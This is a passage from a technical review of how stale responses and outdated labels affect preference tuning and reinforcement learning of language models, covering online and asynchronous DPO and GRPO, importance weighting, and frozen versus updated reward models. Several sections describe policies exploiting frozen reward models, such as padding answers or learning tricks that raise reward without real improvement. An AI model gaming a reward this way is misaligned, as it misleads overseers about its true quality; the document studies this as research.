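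Scores on tests with checkable answers varied much less. Across all the datasets that Pan and colleagues built, the length-controlled win rate ranged from 15.2 to 39.4 percent, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, stayed between 77.5 and 82.2 percent, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed between 60.4 and 64.9. The 10 percent share of the model's own responses that added five points on AlpacaEval 2 raised the GSM8K score by 1.4 points and lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by 1.9.

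## Experiments that vary how often new responses are generated

Each training step changes the model, so the responses it has already generated become more out of date. How old they get depends on $s$, the number of training steps between updates of the generating model, which ranges from $s = 1$ for fully online training to $s = \infty$ for offline training. At $s = 10$, responses are at most nine steps old and 4.5 steps old on average.

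### One model, refreshed at different intervals

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics and on chat. For mathematics, the program Math-Verify compared each final answer with the known one. The researchers used a random correct answer as the chosen response and a random incorrect answer as the rejected response, and they skipped any problem where the sampled answers were all right or all wrong. For chat, they used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B picked the best and worst responses.

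The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges, all in percent.

| Training | $s$ | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
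| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |

The offline runs ended five points behind on Math500 and 30 points behind on AlpacaEval 2 with the older judge. They trained on the model's own responses, so the mismatch that comes with other models' text was absent at the start. Outdated labels can't explain the gap, because the answer checker and the reward model stayed the same at every value of $s$. But the offline runs never generated new responses during training.

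Refreshing the responses only every ten steps recovered 28 of those 30 points, and on Math500 the difference between $s = 100$ and $s = 1$ is well within the standard errors of about 1.2 points. Refreshing only every ten steps did lower the score on one other chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, where the GPT-4o judge gave 38.2 to the offline model, 43.0 at $s = 10$ and about 50 at both $s = 5$ and $s = 1$.

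In the mathematics runs, the reference model was updated along with the generator when $s$ was finite but stayed fixed in the offline run, so part of the five-point gap may come from the changing reference. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference because online training on mathematics with a fixed one led to ever shorter answers and lower rewards. This apparently happened because the starting model's short answers were more often correct.

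The chat runs kept the reference fixed but had few prompts. They trained for 1,500 steps in batches of 32 on 1,000 prompts, so they used each prompt 48 times. If the offline run stored one pair per prompt, it repeated the same pairs up to 48 times, while the online run got a new pair on each pass. Choosing the best checkpoint by its reward on held-out prompts limits the harm from repetition, but the 30 points still combine the effects of the responses' age and of repetition. Storing 48 different pairs per prompt from the starting model would have separated the two effects. Repetition is a less likely explanation for mathematics, where more than 250,000 problems were available.

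Lanchantin and colleagues also found that, with their chat settings, training was too unstable at a refresh interval of $s = 100$, about three passes over the prompts.

Fresh responses also move the model faster towards whatever the judge rewards, making it worse at other things. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. When the same chat training started from the model that had reached 58.7 percent, accuracy fell to 33.3 percent.

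### Which losses tolerate old samples

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, compared how several training methods performed as the samples they trained on became more out of date. They used the gold-model design, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and Pythia policies that summarise Reddit posts. In each round, the policy generated enough summaries for $N$ batches of 512, then trained on them one batch at a time. Every run lasted 256 steps, so the policy generated new summaries 256 times at $N = 1$ and four times at $N = 64$.

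With PPO, the win rate fell roughly logarithmically as $N$ grew, and $N = 2$ was almost as good as $N = 1$. This agrees with the finding by Tang and colleagues that a little shuffling of saved pairs does little harm. When Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted the win rate against drift from the starting model, the results for all values of $N$ lay on about the same curve. Old samples therefore slowed PPO down but didn't worsen the trade-off between quality and drift. Tang and colleagues did find a worse trade-off with fully offline data, though they used a different loss.

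PPO performed best with fresh samples but lost much of its advantage as the samples got older. RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning method, also deteriorated. Online DPO deteriorated least, and at $N = 64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

DPO trains on two summaries per prompt, while the other two methods train on one. To test whether this explained DPO's advantage, Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled two summaries per prompt and trained the policy to imitate the better one. This method also lost performance with old samples, so they suggest that DPO is robust to them because it contrasts a better response with a worse one.

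This result is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that imitation coped with shuffled data better than a contrastive loss did, if imitation depends mainly on the quality of the responses and contrastive losses depend more on how recent they are. Their shuffled data included responses from late in a successful online run, which imitation could copy. In the runs with large $N$, all the summaries in a round came from one older policy, so copying the better of two would gain much less.

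Larger policies lost less performance when trained on old samples. At 410 million parameters, online DPO fell well short of its best result at $N = 16$ and $N = 32$, while at 2.8 billion it came close to its best result even at $N = 64$. Making the reward model larger had no such effect.

Noukhovitch and colleagues ran generation and training at the same time, so that the policy always learned from samples one step old, and found no measurable loss in performance. They trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot and had GPT-4o compare its answers with human-written ones. Its win rate rose from 31.8 to 57.2 percent, the same as in the synchronous run, but the run took 38 percent less time. On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter model reached 52.6 percent with the delay and 52.2 percent without it.

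### Delay and collapse in GRPO

Most evidence on longer delays comes from policy-gradient training on problems with checkable answers, commonly with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt and scores them. It then calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training makes tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and tokens in answers with negative advantages less likely.

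Long answers make fully fresh training slow, because every machine waits for the last answer in the batch. Developers therefore let generation continue with older weights while training goes on. GRPO adds another delay, because no update can happen until the whole group of answers is complete, and the finished answers get older in the meantime (*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). However, *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that generates and trains at the same time while keeping every sample strictly on-policy.

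In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with samples from a policy 0, 8, 16 or 32 steps behind the one being trained. The run without delay was stable. The runs with delays of 8, 16 and 32 steps collapsed around steps 220, 150 and 130, when reward and accuracy dropped abruptly and did not recover. Across four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, a delay of 16 steps lowered average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 3.5 to 7.4 points.

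Their explanation is that the policy overshoots when samples are old. Consecutive gradients are nearly perpendicular with fresh samples but tend to point the same way with old ones, because old samples don't yet reflect the steps just taken. Their correction shrinks the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the two gradients are very closely aligned. At a delay of 16 steps, it brought all four models back to within half a point of fresh training.

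However, the number of steps is not enough to predict a collapse. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied both the refresh interval $S$ and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The table shows when Llama 3.2 models collapsed. The results were the same for models with one and three billion parameters.

| Learning rate | $S = 8$ | $S = 16$ | $S = 32$ |
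|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | Step 32 | Step 32 | Step 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Step 64 | Step 64 | Step 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Stable | Step 160 | Step 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | Step 320 |

Whether a run is stable depends roughly on the product of $S$ and the learning rate, which limits how far the policy can move between refreshes. In this table, every run with a product of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. Doubling $S$ therefore requires halving the learning rate to keep the product the same. Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate.

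The measurements are not precise enough to establish agreement this close. Song and colleagues recorded collapse only at refreshes, so the collapse times at $S = 32$ have to be multiples of 32, and they ran most settings only once. They also found that gradients near the stability limit could stay almost perpendicular until shortly before the collapse. In those cases, the alignment that Xu and colleagues monitor would give only a late warning.

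A lower learning rate can also delay failure without preventing it. At $S = 32$ and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a run improves for 300 steps and then collapses.

### Why importance weights become unstable

The standard correction for old samples is importance sampling. It multiplies each response's contribution by a weight $w$, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older policy $\mu$ that wrote it. For a response of $T$ tokens, this is the product of the ratios for the single tokens:

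$$w = \rho_1 \times \rho_2 \times \cdots \times \rho_T.$$

A response gets twice the weight if the current policy is twice as likely to write it as the policy that generated it. On average, the weighted update then equals the update that fresh samples would give.

The average is correct, but any single batch can be far off, because the weight is a product over all $T$ tokens. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000 if each token has become 1 percent more probable and about 0.00004 if each has become 1 percent less probable. A few responses then determine nearly the whole update.

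Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this problem with the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

When all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of responses in the batch. If 99 of 100 responses have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 100, the effective sample size drops to 3.9, and the update is about as noisy as one from four equally weighted responses.

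Capping the weights at 8 raises the effective sample size in this example to 70, but it undercounts the one response that the current policy has come to favour, so the average is no longer correct. Huang and colleagues found that a cap of 8 delayed collapse longer than the other caps and filters they tried, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still collapsed on competition mathematics with samples up to ten steps old. The effective sample size fell before accuracy dropped sharply. In a task with long answers and several tool calls, capped weights failed at a delay of only two steps.

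Their own method keeps the cap and reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, halving it when the size drops to a quarter of its normal value. Where GRPO-style training subtracts the average score, the method subtracts a value that minimises the noise in the weighted update. At a delay of up to ten steps, it reached 71.6 percent on 500 held-out competition problems, against 72.0 percent with fresh samples, and it remained stable at a delay of 128 steps. The results of Song and colleagues, who trained with plain GRPO and no further correction for old samples, also imply that steps should be smaller for older data.

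DPO has no such weight, and the factor that scales each pair's gradient stays between 0 and $\beta$. The policy may learn little from an old pair, but that pair's weight cannot grow to thousands of times that of another. This probably helps explain why online DPO outlasted the policy-gradient methods in the summarisation experiments, although nobody has isolated the cause.

### Advantage estimates that go stale on their own

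Many systems weight single tokens instead of whole responses, which avoids the enormous products. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *COPC* that this leaves another error uncorrected in PPO-style training. There, each token has its own advantage, an estimate of how much that token improved the expected outcome. This estimate depends on the rest of the response, which the older policy also wrote.

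Suppose the older policy often began a proof by induction but failed to complete it. Most stored proofs that open this way fail, so the opening gets a negative advantage. The policy has since learned to finish such proofs. A weight on the opening tokens corrects for how often the current policy chooses them, but the advantage is still negative, so training discourages an opening that would now succeed. Hu and colleagues call this *advantage staleness*. It can occur even when the stored proofs are correctly labeled as failures.

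COPC also corrects the advantage. A second network, the critic, predicts the final score after each token, and the changes in its prediction add up to the advantage. COPC multiplies each later change by that token's probability ratio, limited to a narrow range. The limit controls the noise, but it makes the corrected estimate describe a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 50.29 percent on mathematics with tools when trained with this correction and 48.11 percent without it. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that answers questions by searching, the averages were 44.57 with the correction and 40.80 without it. The search run without the correction got much worse late in training. On AIME 2025, a competition test, the full method ended at similar accuracy with delays from 8 to 64 steps.

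Correcting advantages alone is not enough. V-trace, an older method that also reweights later steps, scored only 45.35 and 37.80. Hu and colleagues found that a stronger advantage correction generally worked best with looser filtering of mismatched tokens, and vice versa.

Standard DPO avoids this problem because its labels compare complete responses. A judge's preference between two finished proofs doesn't depend on how the current policy would continue either one from its first line.

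### Off-policy training that beats GRPO

Another approach is to choose a loss whose solution doesn't require fresh samples. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, use the same KL-penalised objective as DPO, but with the older generating policy $\mu$ as the reference. Its best policy satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V(x), \qquad V(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

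They estimate $V$ from a group of sampled answers and train the policy to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. For example, if one of four answers is correct with a reward of 1, the other three are incorrect with a reward of 0, and $\beta = 1$, then $V$ is about 0.36. The correct answer should become 1.9 times as probable as under the generating policy, and each incorrect one 0.7 times as probable. Once the policy reaches those ratios, the loss no longer changes it, however old the samples are.

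On three mathematics competitions from 2025, this method, called OAPL, did better than GRPO with importance weights. OAPL refreshed its generator every 50 steps, while the GRPO samples were at most one step old. OAPL was also stable when the generator was refreshed every 100 steps. For code, Ritter and colleagues generated a dataset from the starting model, trained on it for about 400 steps, then generated a second dataset and trained again. The resulting model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, a public model trained with a form of GRPO, and used about 200,000 samples compared with DeepCoder's 650,000.

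These results show that reasoning training can work well without nearly fresh samples. They don't show that older samples are better, because the comparisons changed both the loss and the age of the data. A run of OAPL with a refresh at every step would be the missing control. In the code experiment, Ritter and colleagues also dropped prompts that the starting model never solved and reported the best of four checkpoints, both of which would favour their method. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) developed another loss for reused samples and applied it to preference tuning and mathematics, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

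### A few steps of delay and a dataset years old

A response can be stale whether it was sampled 50 steps ago or comes from a 2023 dataset. In the offline runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, the dataset was new when training began but out of date by the end. Generating a dataset from one's own model therefore helps only while the model stays close to the version that generated it.

These remedies are harder to apply to stored preference datasets. Importance weights and the OAPL loss both need the probability of each response under the model that generated it. An asynchronous system can record this probability when it samples the response, but UltraFeedback contains responses from 17 models, some of them closed, and doesn't include the probabilities. A developer could use a reference model's probabilities instead, as DPO does, but this would no longer correct for the responses having come from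 other models.

An old dataset can also contain responses from stronger models, which helped Zephyr a great deal. Delayed samples lack this advantage because they come from earlier versions of the policy itself, and a version from 50 steps ago usually produces slightly worse responses than the current one. Long delays in these experiments therefore test the effect of stale responses without the benefit that a good stored dataset may offer.

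The largest difference between these experiments and training on old preference data is that the labels here have no time to go out of date. Hu and colleagues report about four minutes per step for mathematics, so a delay of 64 steps lasts a little over four hours. Nobody replaces a reward model or rewrites a labelling guide in that time, and a correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct. Stable training with a delay of 64 or 128 steps is therefore not evidence that training on UltraFeedback's labels from 2023 is safe.

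## Experiments with frozen and updated reward models

In most of the online runs described so far, a frozen reward model labeled the fresh responses. Its labels can become less reliable as the policy changes, even if people's preferences stay the same.

Suppose people like longer answers up to about 200 words and dislike padding beyond that. A reward model trained on answers of 50 to 150 words can rank every stored pair correctly by scoring the longer answer higher. Training a policy against this reward model then pushes its answers to 300 and then 400 words. The reward model scores a 400-word answer above a 300-word one, but people prefer the shorter answer, so the reward model labels the new pair incorrectly.

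More comparisons from the starting model may not help. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider a reward model that cannot reproduce human preferences exactly. Training keeps its errors small where there is data. Even with unlimited pairs from the starting model, the reward model converges to the best fit for the starting model's responses, which is generally not the best fit for a later policy's.

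*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports a real case similar to the example, although its reward came from human demonstrations instead of comparisons. With the reward frozen, the average response length of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Refitting the reward to the policy's recent responses during training suppressed this growth.

This decline doesn't always happen. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an AI judge calibrated before training stayed well calibrated as the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy changed. The gap between the probability it gave that an answer was correct and the actual share of correct answers averaged 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The calibrated judge's average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. The problems had known answers and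 each run covered only 25,600 samples, so the result may not extend to longer training or to questions of taste.

### Buying new labels during training

The early direct test is by Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*. They assumed that a developer can afford a fixed number of labels from the true judge, and asked whether to buy them all at the start or spread them over training. Their method spreads them out:

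1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, the reward model labels the better one, and the policy trains on the pair with DPO.
2. At intervals, the true judge labels a small selection of the recent pairs, usually those whose two responses the reward model scored most alike.
3. The reward model trains on these new labels, and so does the policy.

The reward model never trains on its own labels.

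In four of the tasks Singhal and colleagues used, a program could compute the true reward. The policy had to use as many different nouns as possible, include words from a list of 30, write text to which a larger model assigns high probability and a smaller one low probability, or work out arithmetic expressions step by step. The models were small even for 2024, with 125 million parameters, or 1.3 billion for arithmetic. The researchers first tested three methods that used no new labels, giving each 50,000 stored comparisons. The table shows the final true reward, where higher is better.

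| Method | Nouns | Listed words | Larger against smaller model | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the stored pairs | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with a frozen reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO on new responses, labelled by a frozen reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Fresh responses helped on every task when both runs used the DPO loss, even with a frozen reward model. But Singhal and colleagues found that on most tasks, the frozen model agreed with the true reward less often on pairs from the current policy as training went on. At some points its accuracy was around 50 percent, no better than guessing. Tang and colleagues had seen a similar decline in their gold-model runs.

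Spreading the labels over training gave much better results with far fewer labels. The method used 1,600 comparisons at the start and between 1,000 and 4,000 during training, depending on the task, and ended with higher rewards than the runs on 50,000 stored comparisons. Runs that collected the same small number of comparisons all at the start also did much worse. The true reward used for labelling never changed, so these runs differ mainly in the age of the labelled responses.

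The retrained reward model stayed well above chance as the policy changed and sometimes became more accurate, while the original reward model often fell behind it. A trained policy's two responses are often alike, which could make the pairs harder to judge, but these results make that a less likely explanation for falling accuracy.

Singhal and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the new labels, without a reward model. On the listed-words task, direct training needed 300 labels to reach the reward that their method reached with 100. Their method also reached a higher final reward on the task that compares a larger and a smaller model, and reached the maximum sooner on nouns. It had no clear advantage on arithmetic. An updated reward model can therefore reduce the number of new labels needed on some tasks, because it applies each label to many similar responses.

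The gains were less certain in a realistic chat setting. Singhal and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback prompts, with either GPT-4 or Eurus, a strong reward model, as the true judge. In both cases their method outperformed the alternatives within a small budget. With Eurus as the judge, the updated reward model was more accurate than the frozen one early in training, but by less than on the artificial tasks. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 showed no consistent pattern. Singhal and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval's judge and theirs have different preferences. That is plausible, but the benefit for chat models remains unproven under judges other than the one used in training.

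For mathematics, a program can supply the new labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated a reward model at every training step. A program picked a correct answer that the policy had just written, another language model altered it to make it wrong, and the reward model trained on the pair. With a frozen reward model, accuracy on 500 competition problems collapsed around step 120, from 58 percent to below 52, but updating the reward model prevented this. Still, the reported gain in average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model is only 0.54 points. The gain may be small partly because another model made up the wrong answers, which need not resemble the policy's own mistakes.

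*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a schedule similar to D2PO's. Each iteration updates a reward model on part of the data and then uses it to score the rest.

### Adapting the reward model without new labels

New human labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to get more out of the old ones. They give each stored pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)},$$

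where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy that wrote the responses. This is the importance sampling described earlier, applied to the reward model's training instead of the policy's.

The full ratio would also contain the probability that people prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$, once for the current pairs and once for the stored ones. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences stay the same, so the two probabilities cancel. The method therefore corrects for changes in the responses but not in the standards used to judge them. If the judge would now label a pair differently, a higher weight only gives the outdated label more influence.

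Training goes in stages:

1. Sample about 278,000 pairs from the starting policy, label them with a gold reward model, and train an ordinary reward model on them.
2. Train the policy against it with PPO on 100,000 new responses.
3. Compute the weights under the new policy and retrain the reward model on the same pairs.
4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty, reset the part of PPO that predicts rewards, and go back to step 2.

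The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred each policy's response to the dataset's reference response. The method ran for three stages. The 6.9B model was trained with GRPO instead of PPO.

| Task and policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO, frozen reward model | Reweighted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
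| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Short chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains were large for summaries and about three points for chat. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and final judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent. The two extra rounds of reward-model training lengthened the whole process by about a fifth.

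The weights may contribute little to this. Ackermann and colleagues flatten them heavily, for the same reasons that importance weights are unstable in policy training, by capping the ratio at 10 and then raising it to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a billion times more probable gets a weight of 1.002, and one whose probability has fallen by a factor of $e^{50}$ still gets 0.95, so the retrained reward model is trained on almost the same data as the first.

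Their own ablation supports the same conclusion. In a single run with the 1B model, ordinary PPO won 59.6 percent. Moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5, and the full method reached 71.7. About two thirds of the gain came from letting the policy move further. The remaining four points could come from the weights, or just from replacing the reward model. A retrained model might make different accidental errors, so that the tricks the policy had learned no longer raised its reward. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would have separated these explanations.

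Ackermann and colleagues also tested an earlier method that generates new pairs and labels them automatically. It samples ten responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and marks a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. It then retrains the reward model on these labels, which reflect only what the policy outputs most often. The method did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests, including both summarization tests.

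*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that uses new responses without labelling them. The reward model keeps learning from the old comparisons. At the same time, a second network is trained to distinguish the reward model's internal representations of old responses from those of new ones, and the reward model is trained to make the two indistinguishable. This is meant to ensure that whatever marks a good old response also marks a good new one.

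Most of Wu and Choudhury's experiments transfer preferences between languages or from clean to messy text. One applies DIAL to a changing policy by adapting the reward model after every pass of PPO. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of questions that look harmful, some of which a model should answer and others it should refuse. Over three random seeds, the policy improved faster than with a frozen reward model and did better on held-out prompts.

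Answering or refusing is a simple choice, and the difficulty with DIAL may appear only on more complex tasks. If training works, the new responses are better on average than the old ones. Making the two sets look alike could hide that improvement or match good new responses with bad old ones. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge the general danger that the representations can be aligned incorrectly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a lighter alternative, in which the reward model also takes the policy's internal states as input, giving it information about how the policy is changing.

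### Combining old and new comparisons over several rounds

A developer who collects new labels must decide what to do with the old ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and a new reward model was trained on some combination of the data so far. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had only 70 million. Most settings were run with eight random seeds, which is unusually many.

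They compared three ways of combining the comparisons:

- The newest round only, 1,000 pairs.
- All rounds together, which makes 4,000 pairs by the fourth round.
- A sample from all rounds, kept at the size of a single round.

All three worked far better than stopping after one round. With only one round, the gold score turned negative as the policy moved far from its starting point. Keeping all the data worked best, and the same-size sample did slightly better than the newest round alone.

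The advantage of keeping everything may come from having more data, since Gao and colleagues had found that reward models learn very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The same-size sample is a fairer test of the effect of age. By the fourth round, most of its pairs were old, but it did no worse than entirely new data, so old responses with correct labels were not harmful here.

The design of this comparison favours old data. The policy went back to its original weights at the start of every round, so it passed again through the kinds of text that the early pairs contain. Those pairs would be less useful for a policy that continued from where it had stopped. The old labels also remained correct because the gold model's preferences never changed, unlike in the earlier example of mixed labels from an old and a current judge.

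Updating the reward model did not repair a policy that had already exploited the previous one. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead of the original weights, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its output had become so uniform that training had little variation to learn from. Starting from a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point allowed steady improvement, but some badly affected runs failed to recover. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far gave no clear benefit over using only the newest one, at least at the smaller size. Most methods gained little after the third round.

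Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, studied the timing of updates with a larger policy, Google's Gemma 9B. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro played the part of human raters. In every version, the policy trained on its own fresh responses, so the versions differ mainly in the reward model:

| Version | Who wrote the labelled responses | When the reward model learned from them |
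|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, before policy training |
| Periodic | The latest policy, renewed every 25,600 choices | From scratch each time, on all choices so far |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch of 64 choices |
| Online with exploration | The current policy, with pairs chosen to be informative | After every batch of 64 choices |

The three versions with updates had much higher win rates than the offline version for the same number of choices. This is the clearest evidence in a fairly large model that fresh responses alone miss much of the possible gain. The best version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline version's result at 200,000. That tenfold reduction includes the effect of exploration, which uses an ensemble of 100 small networks to estimate the pair for which the reward model's prediction is most uncertain. Asghari and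 colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

Continual updating alone did not keep training stable. Earlier online methods improved and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Like Singhal and colleagues, they found a separate reward model useful, since updating the policy directly from the choices was not competitive.

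### Judges that change with the policy

Self-rewarding training, in which the policy is its own judge, needs no new labels but can reinforce whatever the model already believes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward for a response is the log-probability that the current policy gives it. Putting that reward into the formula for the best policy, with the current policy as the reference, gives

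$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a model that gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent will give the first answer 69, 84 and 96 percent of the time after one, two and three fully solved rounds. This makes the model more reliable if the first answer is correct, though it has learned nothing new, and compounds the error if that answer is wrong.

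Singhal and colleagues had mixed results when they replaced the separate reward model with the policy's own probabilities. Training failed to converge on the noun and arithmetic tasks and did poorly on the listed-words task, even though the true judge still supplied some labels. However, this version did best on the task that compares a larger and a smaller model, perhaps because the true reward there is a difference of log-probabilities, the same form as the policy's own judgement. A separate copy trained with DPO only on the true labels did about as well as an ordinary reward model, so the trouble probably came from training the policy on its own noisy labels.

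A prompted judge can do better than raw probabilities because it can reason about an answer before grading it. In *RLSR* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model graded its own solutions to integration problems. It wrongly accepted or rejected about 10 percent of them throughout training, but its grades were accurate enough for its solutions to improve.

Complete solutions to harder problems are difficult to grade consistently. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o agreed with human judgements at a rate of 0.32 when it scored complete solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step. The policy therefore generated six candidates for each step, compared them in pairs, and was trained on the best and the worst. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six mathematics tests for models built on Qwen2.5-Math.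 The first column is the model before any self-rewarding.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, grading whole solutions | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, comparing steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, grading whole solutions | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, comparing steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

The last-round drop for the 72B model that graded whole solutions is weak evidence of compounding error, because it comes from two small competition tests where the model lost six problems in all. Most of the 4.7-point gain from comparing steps at 72B comes from the same two tests. The 7B result is more reliable because it shows up on the much larger MATH test, where accuracy rose from 69.5 to 73.3 percent with step comparisons and only from 69.0 to 70.2 percent with whole-solution grades.

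In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the 7B judge went from 92.8 to 92.2 percent on 500 held-out step comparisons over the three rounds, and the 72B judge stayed at 95.6. The sampling error is about one point, so these results show no change, although Zhang and colleagues write that judging improved along with mathematics. The lack of improvement fits the objection that self-rewarding training neglects the judge. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports limited gains when the model acts as a prompted judge, and tries to improve the model's labels by making its different ways of judging agree.

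*J-Zero* (2026) deliberately trains the judge alongside a solver and a challenger that writes the tasks. On RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, the judge's average accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.0 percent, with a gain of nearly five points on hard pairs and a loss of less than one on easy ones. This is better evidence that a judge can improve during such training. But RM-Bench contains the same responses in every round, so a higher score doesn't establish that the judge remains accurate on the solver's latest answers. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates a reward model at every step from its own scores of the current responses, which keeps it trained on the policy's current writing but adds no outside evidence about what people prefer.

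## Rescoring and regenerating existing preference datasets

Scoring stored pairs again with another judge is a more direct way to check whether the labels in real datasets have gone out of date, which the gold-model experiments cannot show. Sun and colleagues relabelled UltraFeedback with PairRM, but only to hold the judge constant between stored and fresh pairs. An audit checks how often the second judge disagrees with the first and whether the disputed pairs do any harm.

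### Five public datasets under one reward model

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, audited five open datasets whose labels come from very different places:

- *TuluDPO* has 272,898 pairs from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback.
- *ORPO*, named after a training method, has 44,218 pairs that its curator picked from other open datasets for their high scores.
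- *UltraFeedback* has GPT-4's ratings.
- *HelpSteer* has human ratings of 10,681 prompts' responses on five qualities, and Djuhera and colleagues used the mean ratings to form pairs.
- *Code-Preference-Pairs* has over 55,000 pairs, each with a working program and a version with deliberately inserted bugs.

They scored every response with FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that Dong and colleagues had released, and checked whether the chosen response got the higher score. In the first four datasets, it did in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Agreement was higher for the code dataset.

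Two judges with exactly the same standard can disagree on about a quarter of preference labels, so this much disagreement doesn't show that a quarter of public labels are out of date. Suppose each judge picks the better response 85 percent of the time and errs at random otherwise. Their labels for the same pair agree with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$, which is in the middle of the range that Djuhera and colleagues found.

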